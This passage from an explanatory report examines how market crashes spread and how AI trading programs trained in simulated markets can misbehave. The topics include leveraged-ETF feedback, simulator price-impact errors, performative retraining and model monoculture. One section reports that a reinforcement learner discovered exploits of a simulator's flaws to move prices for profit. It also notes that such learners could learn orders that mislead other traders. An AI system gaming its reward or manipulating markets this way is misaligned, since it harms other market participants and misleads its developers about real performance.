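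Each forced sale could push the price towards the level that triggered the next one. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19bn of liquidated positions across about 1.6 million accounts in 24 hours. It warned that the true total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation a second. Traders' own losses were smaller than the value of the positions that exchanges closed, because the traders had borrowed most of the exposure.

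When some exchanges, including Hyperliquid, could not find buyers for forced sales at an acceptable price, they used automatic deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions to match those of the losers. This protects the exchange but can create new sellers. A firm that owns bitcoin on one exchange and has bet against it on another is protected from a fall in price until the second exchange closes the bet. The firm then has an unprotected holding and good reason to sell it.

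Binance's rule for valuing collateral also made matters worse. Traders there could use USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as collateral. Binance valued it at the price on its own order book, where it fell to about 65 cents while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had lost little on their positions could therefore be liquidated because USDe temporarily had too few buyers on Binance. Binance later compensated affected customers.

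### South Korea in 2026: selling by formula

The latest case involves leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise investors a fixed multiple of a share's or an index's return each day. Keeping that promise requires the fund to trade in the direction the price has just moved. If a fund has net assets A and promises L times the daily return, it starts the day with exposure of LA. After a return of r, that exposure has grown to LA(1 + r), but the fund's net assets are now A(1 + Lr), so tomorrow it needs LA(1 + Lr). The difference is the amount it has to trade:

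L(L − 1) × r × A

For example, a fund with $100m of investors' money and $100m of borrowing can buy $200m of shares. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $180m and the investors' money is down to $80m. To keep its exposure at twice investors' money, the fund needs only $160m of shares, so it sells $20m. The formula gives the same answer: 2 × 1 × −0.10 × $100m = −$20m.

| Multiple promised | L(L − 1) | Trade after a 10% fall, with $100m of assets |
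|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Sell $20m |
| 3 | 6 | Sell $60m |
| −1 | 2 | Sell $20m |
| −2 | 6 | Sell $60m |

The funds with negative multiples are inverse funds, which gain when the price falls. After a gain, they must sell to increase their bet against the share. Funds that bet on opposite outcomes therefore trade in the same direction at the close, and their orders add up.

Sixteen funds of this type, fourteen leveraged and two inverse, began trading in South Korea on 27 May 2026. Each tracked either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix, two chipmakers that together make up about half of the KOSPI, the main Korean share index. Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) had hoped to draw investors who were already buying such funds abroad back to the Korean market, according to its *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). *Leveraged chip ETFs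 under scrutiny in Korea* (2026) reports that the funds' combined assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won (about $12bn) before falling to 9.92 trillion.

One fund listed in Hong Kong was bigger than all of them. *韩国综指大跌9.99%，全球做多三星、海力士杠杆基金跌幅超20%！韩国监管直指产品多重风险* (李, 2026) puts the largest double-return fund on SK Hynix at HK$132bn (about $17bn) on 22 June. At that size, if SK Hynix falls 10%, the fund has to cut its exposure by 2 × 0.10 × HK$132bn, or about HK$26bn, before the next day. The fund held swaps with investment banks instead of shares, but a bank that hedges its side of the swap has to make the same trade. On 23 June the KOSPI fell 9.99%, and several leveraged funds on the two chipmakers lost more than 20%.

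*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) estimates the resulting flows for funds worldwide. After the Korean launch, the trades that the formula required in SK Hynix averaged 22.4% of the share's daily trading value and reached 50.4% on the busiest day. AMRO, which monitors East and South-East Asian economies, notes that the Korean funds' assets never reached 1% of the two companies' market value. It also puts rebalancing by US leveraged funds at about $50bn a day, which is much more than in Korea but only about 1.6% of trading in S&P 500 futures.

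Zhao argues that when a fund's order is very large for its market, being predictable makes it harmful. Earlier studies of US funds found roughly the opposite, that predictable trades are fairly harmless because other traders can prepare to take the other side. In Zhao's account, if American chip shares rise overnight, traders know by the opening in Seoul that the funds will have to buy at the close. The traders buy in the morning, which pushes the price up and obliges the funds to buy more. They then sell to the funds at a price that their own purchases helped to raise, and much of the excess disappears over the following day. None of these traders needs to be large or to coordinate with the others.

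Zhao tests this with US news that arrives before the Korean market opens. If Korean shares respond only to the news, the response should last. For Samsung and SK Hynix after the launch, about 75% of the first day's response had reversed by the next close. The same two shares showed no such reversal before the launch, nor did other Korean shares after it or US shares with leveraged funds. In a calibrated model, SK Hynix's annualised volatility over nine weeks would have been 100.0% without the feedback, compared with the actual 136.7%. The rebalancing mainly made the share price swing more along the way, and had only a modest effect on how far it eventually fell.

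The reversal is good evidence that something distorted closing prices. The volatility estimate is less reliable because it depends on the model. The two chipmakers were also at the centre of a worldwide argument about AI spending that summer, so investors may have begun overreacting to US chip news when trading their shares at about the time the funds appeared.

The KOSPI had already fallen more than 12% in one day in March, before the Korean funds existed. *Leveraged ETFs may have fuelled Kospi plunge* suggested that older leveraged funds might have added to the selling, but attributed much of it to Korea's dependence on Middle Eastern oil.

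In June the Bank of Korea called the single-share funds' effect on the market limited, but by September it had concluded that demand for leveraged funds widened the swings, 김 (2026) reports in *레버리지 ETF 영향 제한적→변동성 키운 요인…한은 입장 바뀐 이유는?*. A deputy governor still said that expectations for memory chips had mattered most. Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for 69.3% of the index's fall from 9,100 to 5,500. The central bank also blamed sales by foreign investors and the unwinding of record borrowing by individuals, according to 홍 (2026), in *[통화신용보고서] 반도체주 쏠림에 주가 변동성 ↑⋯"시장 복원력 키워야*.

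The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) treats the Korean volatility as evidence that rebalancing by leveraged funds "can amplify falls in equity prices", but does not estimate how much of the fall the funds caused. It also found that spillovers to other markets were limited.

Within Korea, the effect does seem to have spread from one share to another. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (Woo, 2026) extends the feedback gain to several shares. Suppose two shares each have a gain of 0.6, and a 1% fall in either also causes fund sales that push the other down by 0.3%. Someone who examined each share separately would expect a 1% shock to become a 2.5% fall. But if the shock hits both shares, the joint gain is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and both fall by 10%.

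Woo's data suggest that in Korea the influence ran mainly from SK Hynix to Samsung. After the launch, a rise or fall in SK Hynix began to distort Samsung's closing price as well, and part of that distortion reversed overnight. A link that strong was very rare among 182 pairs of other large Korean shares. Woo attributes roughly 41% of the variance in Samsung's closing-price distortion to SK Hynix's funds, though this estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly such distortions fade.

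There is less agreement on the remedy. AMRO suggests that funds spread their trades over a longer period, and in July the Korean authorities asked them to do so. In Zhao's simulation, spreading the trades increases volatility, because traders can still predict the size of the order from overnight news and buy or sell at the opening. Zhao prefers splitting the order in two, with one trade at the opening auction for the overnight price change and another at the close for the rest.

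Korea also required investors to deposit 30 million won in cash and complete practice trades. Daily trading in the funds fell from over 11 trillion won to under 0.9 trillion within a month, according to 송 (2026) in *하루 11조→9000억…한달만에 삼전닉스 레버리지 거래 91% 급감*. But the rebalancing flows at the close may not have fallen as much, because the rebalancing formula depends on a fund's assets rather than on how often investors trade its units.

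### Speed, shared positions and fixed rules

One way to separate the causes is to remove an ingredient from each episode and consider whether the damage would still have occurred.

| Episode | Speed | Similar positions | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 6 May 2010 | Probably needed | Not needed | Contributed |
| 15 October 2014 | Needed for so brief a swing | No evidence | None identified |
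| 10 October 2025 | Made it worse | Needed | Needed |
| South Korea, 2026 | Not needed | Not needed | Enough, given the funds' size |

If the mutual fund company had spread its 2010 sale over five hours, slower buyers would have had time to arrive. More time would have helped less in 2007, because most of the natural buyers already owned the falling shares and were losing money. In 2025, an extra day would have let some traders add cash to their accounts, but a crowd of heavily indebted traders betting on higher prices would still have been vulnerable to a large enough fall.

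The Korean funds traded mainly around the close, on a schedule simple enough for a person to follow with a calculator. One very large fund would have produced the same order as several funds holding the same position. The rule was dangerous because the trades it required were large relative to trading in one share. The same formula has had modest effects when applied to broad US indices.

None of these episodes is evidence about trading strategies that AI systems have learned for themselves. The 2010 program followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and the Korean funds and the crypto exchanges applied published formulas. The quantitative funds of 2007 did use statistical models, but Khandani and Lo could reproduce the pattern of losses with a rule that needed no training. The official report on the Treasury market episode describes what the trading firms' programs did but does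 not establish how they made their decisions.

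## What goes wrong when strategies are trained in simulated markets?

A program that learns to trade by trial and error makes mistakes, which cost money on a live exchange. Developers therefore train it in a simulated market, where software generates all the other traders' orders. The program learns whatever strategy makes money against that software. If the simulated traders respond to its orders in ways that real traders would not, that strategy can lose money or disturb prices in a real market.

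### Three kinds of practice market

The most common kind of simulated market replays past trading. It works through an exchange's record of every order, cancellation and trade in sequence, rebuilding the order book after each entry. At set times, the trading program reads the book and sends an order, which the simulator matches against the recorded ones. A scoring rule turns the program's cash and holdings into a reward. Reinforcement learning repeats this process over many recorded days, making well-rewarded actions more likely. The developers then test the trained program on days they kept out of training.

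Recorded orders do not react to a simulated trade. In the order book at the start, a fund's sale of 2,000 shares lowered the best bid from $100.00 to $99.80. Suppose the next entry in the record is a bid for 500 shares at $100.00. Replay adds that bid anyway, which returns the best bid to $100.00. A real buyer who had just seen the price drop might have bid $99.85 or waited.

Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, tested replay with a program that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of trading. The price rose because the purchases used up the recorded offers, which nobody replaced. Once the program stopped, the price quickly fell back, because the recorded sellers had set their prices in a market that never rose. Replay therefore makes small orders look almost harmless and can exaggerate the immediate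 effect of very large ones, but it shows no lasting effect from either.

Agent-based simulators replace the recording with artificial traders that follow rules. ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2020) is a well-known example. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard population of 1,000 traders. Each one forecasts returns from the gap between the price and the share's underlying value, the recent trend, and random noise, with weights that differ between traders. If a new strategy pushes the price up, trend followers buy and value investors sell, so the market does react to the strategy.

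It is hard to choose a realistic mix of traders for a simulated market because public data do not show who placed which order and firms keep their strategies secret, as Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*. Developers can adjust the mix until the simulated market resembles a real one, but several mixes may match it equally well and respond differently to a new trader. According to *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), simulators like ABIDES also have trouble matching the fine structure of real order flow.

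Some researchers now use language models as the traders in their simulators, which makes the population more varied but harder to control. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, gave the investors in two such simulators increasingly cautious personalities and held everything else fixed. In five of six cases, at least one step towards caution made the average order larger. In one group of value investors, orders rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of their wealth between the two most cautious settings.

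Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether investors simulated by language models change trading style for the reasons behavioural finance predicts. Investors prompted to be averse to losses behaved as expected in all four models tested. Investors prompted to be sensitive to mispricing did not reliably move towards value investing in any of the models when prices strayed from estimated value. This failure matters for studying crashes because value investors are among the traders whose buying can stop a fall.

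The third kind, a learned simulator, is a model trained on market data to generate orders or prices. Coletta and Moulin's team replaced the whole population of simulated traders with a single model, the "World Agent". It takes as input a summary of the market, including the balance between bids and offers, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, the recent return and the direction of recent market orders. It generates one action, such as a new limit order or a cancellation. The simulated exchange carries out the action and updates the order book, and the model receives the new summary. A trading strategy's orders enter the same book, so they change the summary and can affect the model's next action.

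They trained one version with two neural networks trained against each other, a generator that produced orders and a discriminator that learned to distinguish them from real ones. *MarS*, a Microsoft system described by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), instead predicts each order from those before it, somewhat as a language model predicts words. Its largest order model has about a billion parameters. A second model generates activity a minute at a time, which keeps the individual orders consistent with a broader trend. Users can add their own orders or describe the scenario they want. Li and colleagues present training trading agents as one of the system's main uses.

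Some newer simulators use diffusion, a technique that turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. *Painting the market* (2025) converts order-book histories into images and generates new ones this way, while TRADES generates the orders themselves. The survey *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) reports that the developers of TRADES evaluated both how useful the synthetic data was and how the simulator responded to a trading agent. *TradeFM* (2026) compares a learned simulator with nine months of real data not used to train it, and proposes the simulator as a background market for training other programs and for stress tests.

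### Why a realistic market can react unrealistically

Most validation compares generated data with real data. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) is the standard benchmark. For each market property, such as the gap between the best bid and ask, it builds one histogram from real data and another from generated data, then measures the distance between them. Suppose the gap is one cent 70% of the time in the real market, two cents 20% of the time and three cents 10% of the time, while the simulator gives 60%, 25% and 15%. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 0.10. Scores range from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms that don't overlap.

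The benchmark repeats the comparison under different conditions, for example at each hour of the day. It also trains a neural network to tell real order books from generated ones. On Alphabet shares that network scored 0.83, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect, so the generated data was still detectably different. Every model's errors grew the longer it ran. Each generated order becomes part of the input for the next one, so small mistakes accumulate and lead the simulator into situations its training data never contained.

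Nagy and colleagues include one test of how simulated prices react, which measures the average price change after a single event such as a market order or a cancellation. The best simulator came close to the response curves from real data, with an average error of 2.45, while the worst had an average error of 126. But a pension fund's sale consists of hundreds of orders over several hours, and they left the response to a sale that large for later work.

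Coletta and Jerome's team distinguish "realism in isolation", which is how a simulator looks when nobody trades in it, from "interactive realism", which is how it responds to an outside trader. A simulator that replays a recorded day has realism in isolation, because it matches that day's statistics perfectly, but it lacks interactive realism because it doesn't react to the trader's orders.

A simulator learned from historical data can produce the wrong price response to a trade. In that data, prices often rise after large purchases, partly because the purchases push them up and partly because the buyers had good news. A model can predict the next order without separating these two causes. When a program in training buys without any news, the simulated market may therefore respond as if the buyer had good news.

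Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested responses to large trades directly. Studies of real markets find that such a trade moves the price by roughly

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where σ is daily volatility, Q is the size of the trade, V is the day's volume and Y is a constant of about 0.5. This is the square-root rule from Kohli's main simulation. Impact grows more slowly than the trade because other traders refill the book between one small order and the next. After the trade ends, the impact fades to about two-thirds of its peak fairly soon, and to about half after ten times as long as the trade itself took.

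Nigmatulin and colleagues started five learned simulators from real data for January 2026, which the models had not seen in training. They inserted 100 small market orders in one direction, spaced so that the test trader sent 10% of all market orders. They ran each test once with purchases and once with sales, and took half the difference between the two results as the impact, which removes any drift that would have happened anyway. They also ran the tests with the inserted orders hidden from the model, which shows how much of the price change comes from using up offers alone. The results for the chipmaker AMD were as follows.

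| Market | Distance from real data | Exponent (square root = 0.5) | Y | Impact long after trading, as a multiple of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | – | 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Replay | 0.060 | no impact | no impact | no impact |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 |
| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
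| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 |

All five simulators reacted to trades, which replay cannot do. But the impact was 4 to 17 times too large and grew too quickly with the size of the trade. With an exponent of 0.93, a trade four times as large moves the price 3.6 times as far instead of twice as far. In four of the five simulators, long after the test trader had stopped, the price was still beyond the peak it reached during the trading. In GDN the price fell back, but this proves little because GDN's prices drifted so much on their own. The same pattern appeared in all 25 combinations of simulator and share.

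The first column did not predict the others. Of the five learned simulators, Mamba3 produced the data closest to the real AMD record, yet its impact was more than three times that of S5-120M, which ranked fourth for closeness. A developer who chose the simulator with the most realistic data would have ended up with one of the worst for training an execution algorithm.

Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this failure to short memory. The models use only the last 500 to 4,000 messages, while the AMD test ran for about 40,000, so by the end their input no longer includes the price before the trade began. The two models with the longer memory did no better, although 4,000 messages is only a tenth of the test. The failure did not appear in Coletta and Jerome's tests, where the impact of market orders settled at about two-thirds of its peak, but limit orders wrongly moved the price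 in their simulator more than market orders did.

### Missing price impact and invisible competitors

Replay and these five simulators make opposite errors, but both can train a program to sell too quickly. In replay, selling quickly has no lasting cost. In a simulator where impact never fades, the cost does last, but slowing down does little to reduce it because the price doesn't recover while the program waits. A person chose the settings behind the mutual fund company's hurried sale in 2010, but a program trained in either kind of market might learn to sell in a similar way by itself.

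Developers can add the missing reaction by hand. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) starts from a simulator in which the rate of each kind of order depends on the current book. The simulator reproduced many market statistics well, but after a large trade ended "the book evolves as if nothing happened". The paper adds a tally of recent buying and selling that gives less weight to older trades. The simulator uses this tally to make later trades more likely to go the other way, so the price gradually recovers. *OOM-RL* (2026) instead trains a program on the costs of actual trading, such as poor prices and shortages of buyers. This avoids the simulator's errors, but the program makes its early mistakes in the live market.

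Even a simulator that modelled price impact perfectly would miss competitors who are about to make the same trade. Suppose daily volatility is 2% and a firm wants to buy 1% of the day's volume. With Y set to 1 for simplicity, the square-root rule gives a cost of 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. If ten firms train on similar data and all decide to buy the same amount, together they want 10% of the day's volume, and the cost rises to 2% × √0.10, or about 0.63%. If the forecast gain is 0.4%, the trade would be profitable for one firm buying alone but would lose money when all ten buy.

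| Firms making the trade | Share of daily volume | Cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.40% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.63% | −0.23% |

Each firm's own test shows a profit of 0.20%, but every firm loses money. No firm could find the error through its own tests, however careful, because the other nine firms' orders are missing from both the historical record and any simulator trained on it. With Y at the measured value of about 0.5, the cost is 0.1% for a firm trading alone and 0.32% for each firm when all ten trade, which is still about three times as much.

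The calculation treats ten simultaneous trades as one large trade, which is reasonable if other traders cannot tell them apart. It is also at the limit of the evidence, because the studies behind the rule only cover participation up to about 10%. Crowding can start when firms trade together like this, and if the ten firms later need to sell together, the same calculation applies to the fall in price, perhaps in a thinner market.

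### Too few crashes to learn from

US shares trade for about 98,000 minutes a year. The mutual fund's sale in 2010 took about 20 of them, or 0.02%. A simulator trained to minimise its average error over such a year could get those minutes completely wrong with almost no effect on that average. The errors would barely affect standard validation scores either. To check one property under different values of another, LOB-Bench sorts the data into ten equal groups and weights the results by how common each condition is. Even the most extreme group contains a tenth of the data, so it consists mostly of ordinary busy moments.

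Many training sets contain no comparable crash. The main model in LOB-Bench learned from 2022 data, and the five models that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested learned from data on eight shares between 2022 and 2025. Asking a simulator for a crash does not fully solve the problem. When a user describes a scenario to MarS in words, it looks up similar episodes in historical records to guide the simulation, so for an unprecedented crash the closest episodes it can find are milder.

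Nigmatulin and colleagues measured how simulators can fail outside their training data, although they tested an unfamiliar share and not a crash. Of their five shares, only the video-game company Electronic Arts was missing from the training data. The simulators' values of Y ranged from about 2 to 9 on AMD and Microsoft, but from 12 to 50 on Electronic Arts, compared with a realistic value of 0.5. The simulated response for Electronic Arts was still smooth and plausible, so a user could not have told from its shape that its size was wrong by a factor of up to 100.

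In a crash, a simulator could make the opposite error and understate the price impact of trades. If its training data contained few cases of market makers withdrawing, it might keep supplying bids throughout the crash, and a program trained in it would learn that it can always sell. Replaying a real crash can teach the program to recognise the warning signs, but not how much its own selling would worsen the crash, because the recorded price recovers at the same minute however much the program sells.

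A trading program can also create strange market conditions by itself during training. Learned simulators are trained on historical orders and, in some designs, on situations that their own output has created. A new program's trading resembles neither, and Coletta and colleagues (2023) expect that it will almost certainly produce situations that were absent from the simulator's training, including hostile ones.

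### Strategies that exploit the simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a strategy to maximise reward, and exploiting a mistake in the simulator can earn more than any real opportunity. Coletta and Jerome's team looked for such mistakes in a World Agent simulator published in 2022. They began with a deliberately naive market maker, which quoted the same quantity at a fixed distance on either side of the price and refreshed its quotes every five seconds. It never adjusted to the shares it had accumulated or to signs of informed trading. Those risks should have hurt it in a real market, but it made steady profits in the simulator.

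Their second strategy exploited the simulator's reliance on the balance between bids and offers. Real prices tend to rise when there are more shares on the bid side, but the simulator had learned to exaggerate this effect. The strategy kept a bid for 200 shares one step below the best bid and an offer of only 20. The simulator treated the large bid as a sign of demand and generated orders that raised the price, while the strategy bought shares. After ten minutes the strategy sold everything, and the gain from the price rise exceeded the cost of selling.

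A third strategy needed no forecasting. The simulator priced each new order relative to the current best price, so when the strategy placed one small sell order below the best ask, the simulator priced all its later sell orders lower too. The strategy had meanwhile placed a larger sell order, so it was betting on falling prices while its small order pushed them down.

The researchers designed these three strategies by hand after studying the simulator. They then trained a reinforcement learner whose only inputs were its own holdings and the gap between the best bid and ask prices. It learned a mixture of the first two strategies without any hint. When it held many shares, it placed a large bid just below the market, which pushed up the value of its shares. When it had sold more than it held, it placed a large sell order to push the price down.

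Adding more market information to the simulator made the exploits less profitable but did not remove them. Coletta and colleagues recommend making simulators too hard rather than too easy, and including trading strategies in the simulator's own training so that it learns to resist them. These findings concern one family of simulators from 2022 and 2023, and newer designs may have different weaknesses. The tests also took place entirely inside the simulator, so they do not show what the learned strategy would do in a live market, where it might lose money. But other firms' programs also use the balance of the order book to predict prices, so large one-sided orders could move a real market too, at least until those programs adapted.

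The team stresses that its strategies are not market manipulation, because every order had a reasonable chance of being filled. But unless its designers penalise manipulation in the reward, a reinforcement learner could learn to place orders that mislead other traders because such orders are profitable.

### Retraining on a market the model has changed

Firms retrain their models as new data arrive. If a model's trades have moved prices, the new data reflect those effects, and so does any simulator trained on the data. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast "performative" if it changes the outcome it predicts.

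Let θ be a forecast of the average return on some share, and suppose that trading on the forecast changes the actual average to μ + εθ. Here μ is the return if nobody uses the forecast, and ε measures how strongly use affects the outcome. Each retraining sets the forecast equal to the average in the latest data, so the next forecast is μ + εθ. The process settles when the forecast reproduces itself, which requires θ = μ + εθ, or

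θ = μ/(1 − ε)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this value by ε, so retraining converges if |ε| is below 1. With μ = 0.1% and ε = 0.5, the forecasts are 0.1%, 0.15%, 0.175% and so on, approaching 0.2%.

At 0.2% the forecast is exactly right and will pass any test on fresh data. But half the return exists only because firms trade on the forecast, so if they stop, the average falls to 0.1%. A firm can underestimate this effect. Suppose ten firms share the forecast and each contributes 0.05 to ε. A firm that measures only its own influence will expect the forecast to settle at 0.1%/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.105%, and may attribute the rest of the 0.2% to skill.

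Trading on a signal can also weaken it, which makes ε negative. The sign of ε depends partly on when firms buy. If they buy during the period over which they measure the return, their purchases raise that return. If they finish buying before the period begins, they have already pushed up the starting price, so less of the gain remains.

| Training round | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 | ε = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
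| 1 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 2 | 0.150% | 0.050% | −0.050% |
| 3 | 0.175% | 0.075% | 0.175% |
| 4 | 0.188% | 0.063% | −0.163% |
| 5 | 0.194% | 0.069% | 0.344% |
| Settles at | 0.200% | 0.067% | never |

Moderate erosion is harmless because the forecast shrinks to match what remains of the opportunity. Strong erosion makes the forecast alternate between buying and selling, with larger swings each time. Slower retraining can prevent this. For example, when ε = −1.5, the forecast converges to 0.04% if each round moves it only halfway to the new average. When ε is above 1, smaller steps only delay the growth of the forecast, which continues in one direction.

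Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition for models in general. Let ε now be the most that the distribution of the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Let γ measure how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and let L measure how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

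ε < γ/L

A sharply curved loss limits how far the model moves when the data change, while a high L lets a small change in the data move it a long way. For the squared error in the trading example, γ and L are equal, so the condition again requires an effect smaller than 1. A stable model is the best fit to the data it helps to create, but a different model might have led to a better outcome.

In the first version of *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (April 2026), Meng and Chen apply the idea to a whole market. In their model, investors who use AI receive signals with a shared error. If the error is pessimistic, they all sell and the price falls. The fall damages the company, for example by making it harder to borrow, so the next round of data looks worse and retrained models become more pessimistic. A fraction β of any gap between price and underlying value carries over into the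 next period's value.

The strength of the loop is r = φρβ/λ′, where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are and λ′ is how far a given trade moves the price. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), the same form as the feedback gain. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. If β is zero, the loop disappears, but similar signals still make prices more volatile.

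These percentages are much less certain than the formula suggests. The estimate of β is based on how long prices stay away from value, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that this does not establish cause and effect. The value for φ is based on fund managers' holdings becoming more alike, which can happen without AI.

Meng and Chen's formula also implies that a larger price impact makes a market safer, whereas in the feedback gain it makes a market more fragile. They describe a falling λ′ as a loss of market depth, but they define λ as the inverse of depth, so a falling λ′ should mean a deeper market. Their claim that risk accelerates as more investors adopt AI relies on λ′. The model is better evidence that retraining could amplify a shock than of how large the amplification would be.

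The loop is also far from unstable at the paper's estimates. The stability condition requires a certain quantity to stay below 1. That quantity can be at most β(1 + ρ²), which is 0.38 when β is 0.28 and ρ is 0.60.

### Could a shared simulator synchronise firms?

If many firms trained their trading programs in the same simulator, the programs might learn the same mistakes and make the same trades. This would be monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same models, data or providers, so their errors are correlated even though no firm copies another. This effect on live markets is a hypothesis. The simulator studies described here test one trading strategy at a time or compare simulators with one another, and none follows several firms from a common simulator into a real market.

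Parts of the hypothesis are plausible. Microsoft has published the code for MarS, so firms could easily start from the same code. Simulator errors also seem consistent across shares. When Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked learned simulators by how badly they misjudged price impact, the order was nearly the same for all five shares. Firms that shared one of those simulators would therefore tend to misjudge trading costs in the same direction across many shares at once. Two firms might well find the same exploit too, because the ones Coletta and Jerome's team found were simple enough for a small reinforcement learner to rediscover.

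Other parts of the argument are doubtful. Firms choose different rewards, risk limits and trading horizons, and reinforcement learning can produce different strategies from the same simulator when only the random starting point changes. Firms also test programs with small amounts of real money before relying on them, which should expose a strategy that works only against a simulator's mistakes. These tests would not expose the crowding error, because ten small trials cost almost nothing even when they all make the same trades at once.

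To test directly whether sharing a simulator makes firms trade alike, researchers would need to know which firms trained in which simulator. They could then check whether the orders of firms that shared a simulator became more alike than those of firms that used the same historical data in different simulators. Exchanges and regulators can already see who places each order, but they would have to ask firms how they trained their trading programs.

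## Do traders that use similar AI models act alike?

A shared AI model is only one reason traders can sell the same share at the same time. Another is herding, which means copying other traders or acting on what one infers they know. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give the example of GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares small investors drove up in 2021 by following a social trend rather than an estimate of the company's value.

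In a monoculture, traders can act alike without watching or copying one another. Kohli notes that by October 1987 institutions held $60–90bn of shares under portfolio insurance, a family of formulas for selling as prices fell. When prices fell, all of these institutions therefore had much the same instruction to follow. Crowding, as among the quantitative funds of August 2007, can result from herding, monoculture or coincidence.

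The remedy depends on whether traders act alike because they copy one another (herding) or because they use the same model (monoculture). Hiding traders' orders from one another would weaken herding but would not affect monoculture. People who ask the same chatbot for advice are a borderline case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. Since they don't see what the others do, it is closer to monoculture, though someone who looked only at their orders might mistake it for herding.

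### How many independent traders is a crowd worth?

Suppose N traders each place an order, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two traders' orders, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ:

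N + N(N − 1)ρ = N[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order, [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. For n independent traders that variance would be 1/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent traders:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 100 traders and ρ = 0.2, the effective number of independent traders is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. The standard deviation of the traders' total orders is about 46, compared with 10 if they were independent. This is roughly the same as having five independent traders who each place orders twenty times as large.

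| Correlation ρ | Effective number among 100 traders | Standard deviation of total orders | Effective number among unlimited traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 84 | 1.4 |

Adding traders barely helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand traders with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about five independent traders, and their total orders have a standard deviation of 448, compared with 32 if they were independent.

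A single value of ρ can be misleading, however, because correlation may be low on most days and very high on the afternoon when every program reads the same headline. Correlated trading is also not always harmful. If a company has become more valuable, its share price should rise, and it will rise sooner if many traders buy together. The harm comes from shared errors, and most of the research on language models is an attempt to measure them.

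### Ten forecasters worth about 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated betting market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each copy started with $100, saw the current prices and bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had an average correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to about 1.5. All ten were right or all ten were wrong far more often than if their errors had been independent.

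The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the nine extra copies do not appear to have improved accuracy.

Much of the similarity seems to come from the last stage of training, in which developers train a model to give the answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared another model family, Tulu 3, before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. After this stage, the copies mostly give the same answer even when their output includes some randomness.

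Models from different developers had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as much as using models from different developers would have.

The figure of 1.4 comes from testing one small model on one set of questions. Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions about popular misconceptions, where models trained on similar text could be expected to get the same questions wrong. None of the tests involved trading on news. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) provides some evidence from trading itself, finding that separate language models shared the error of being too optimistic in their live trading calls.

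### Do language models follow the crowd?

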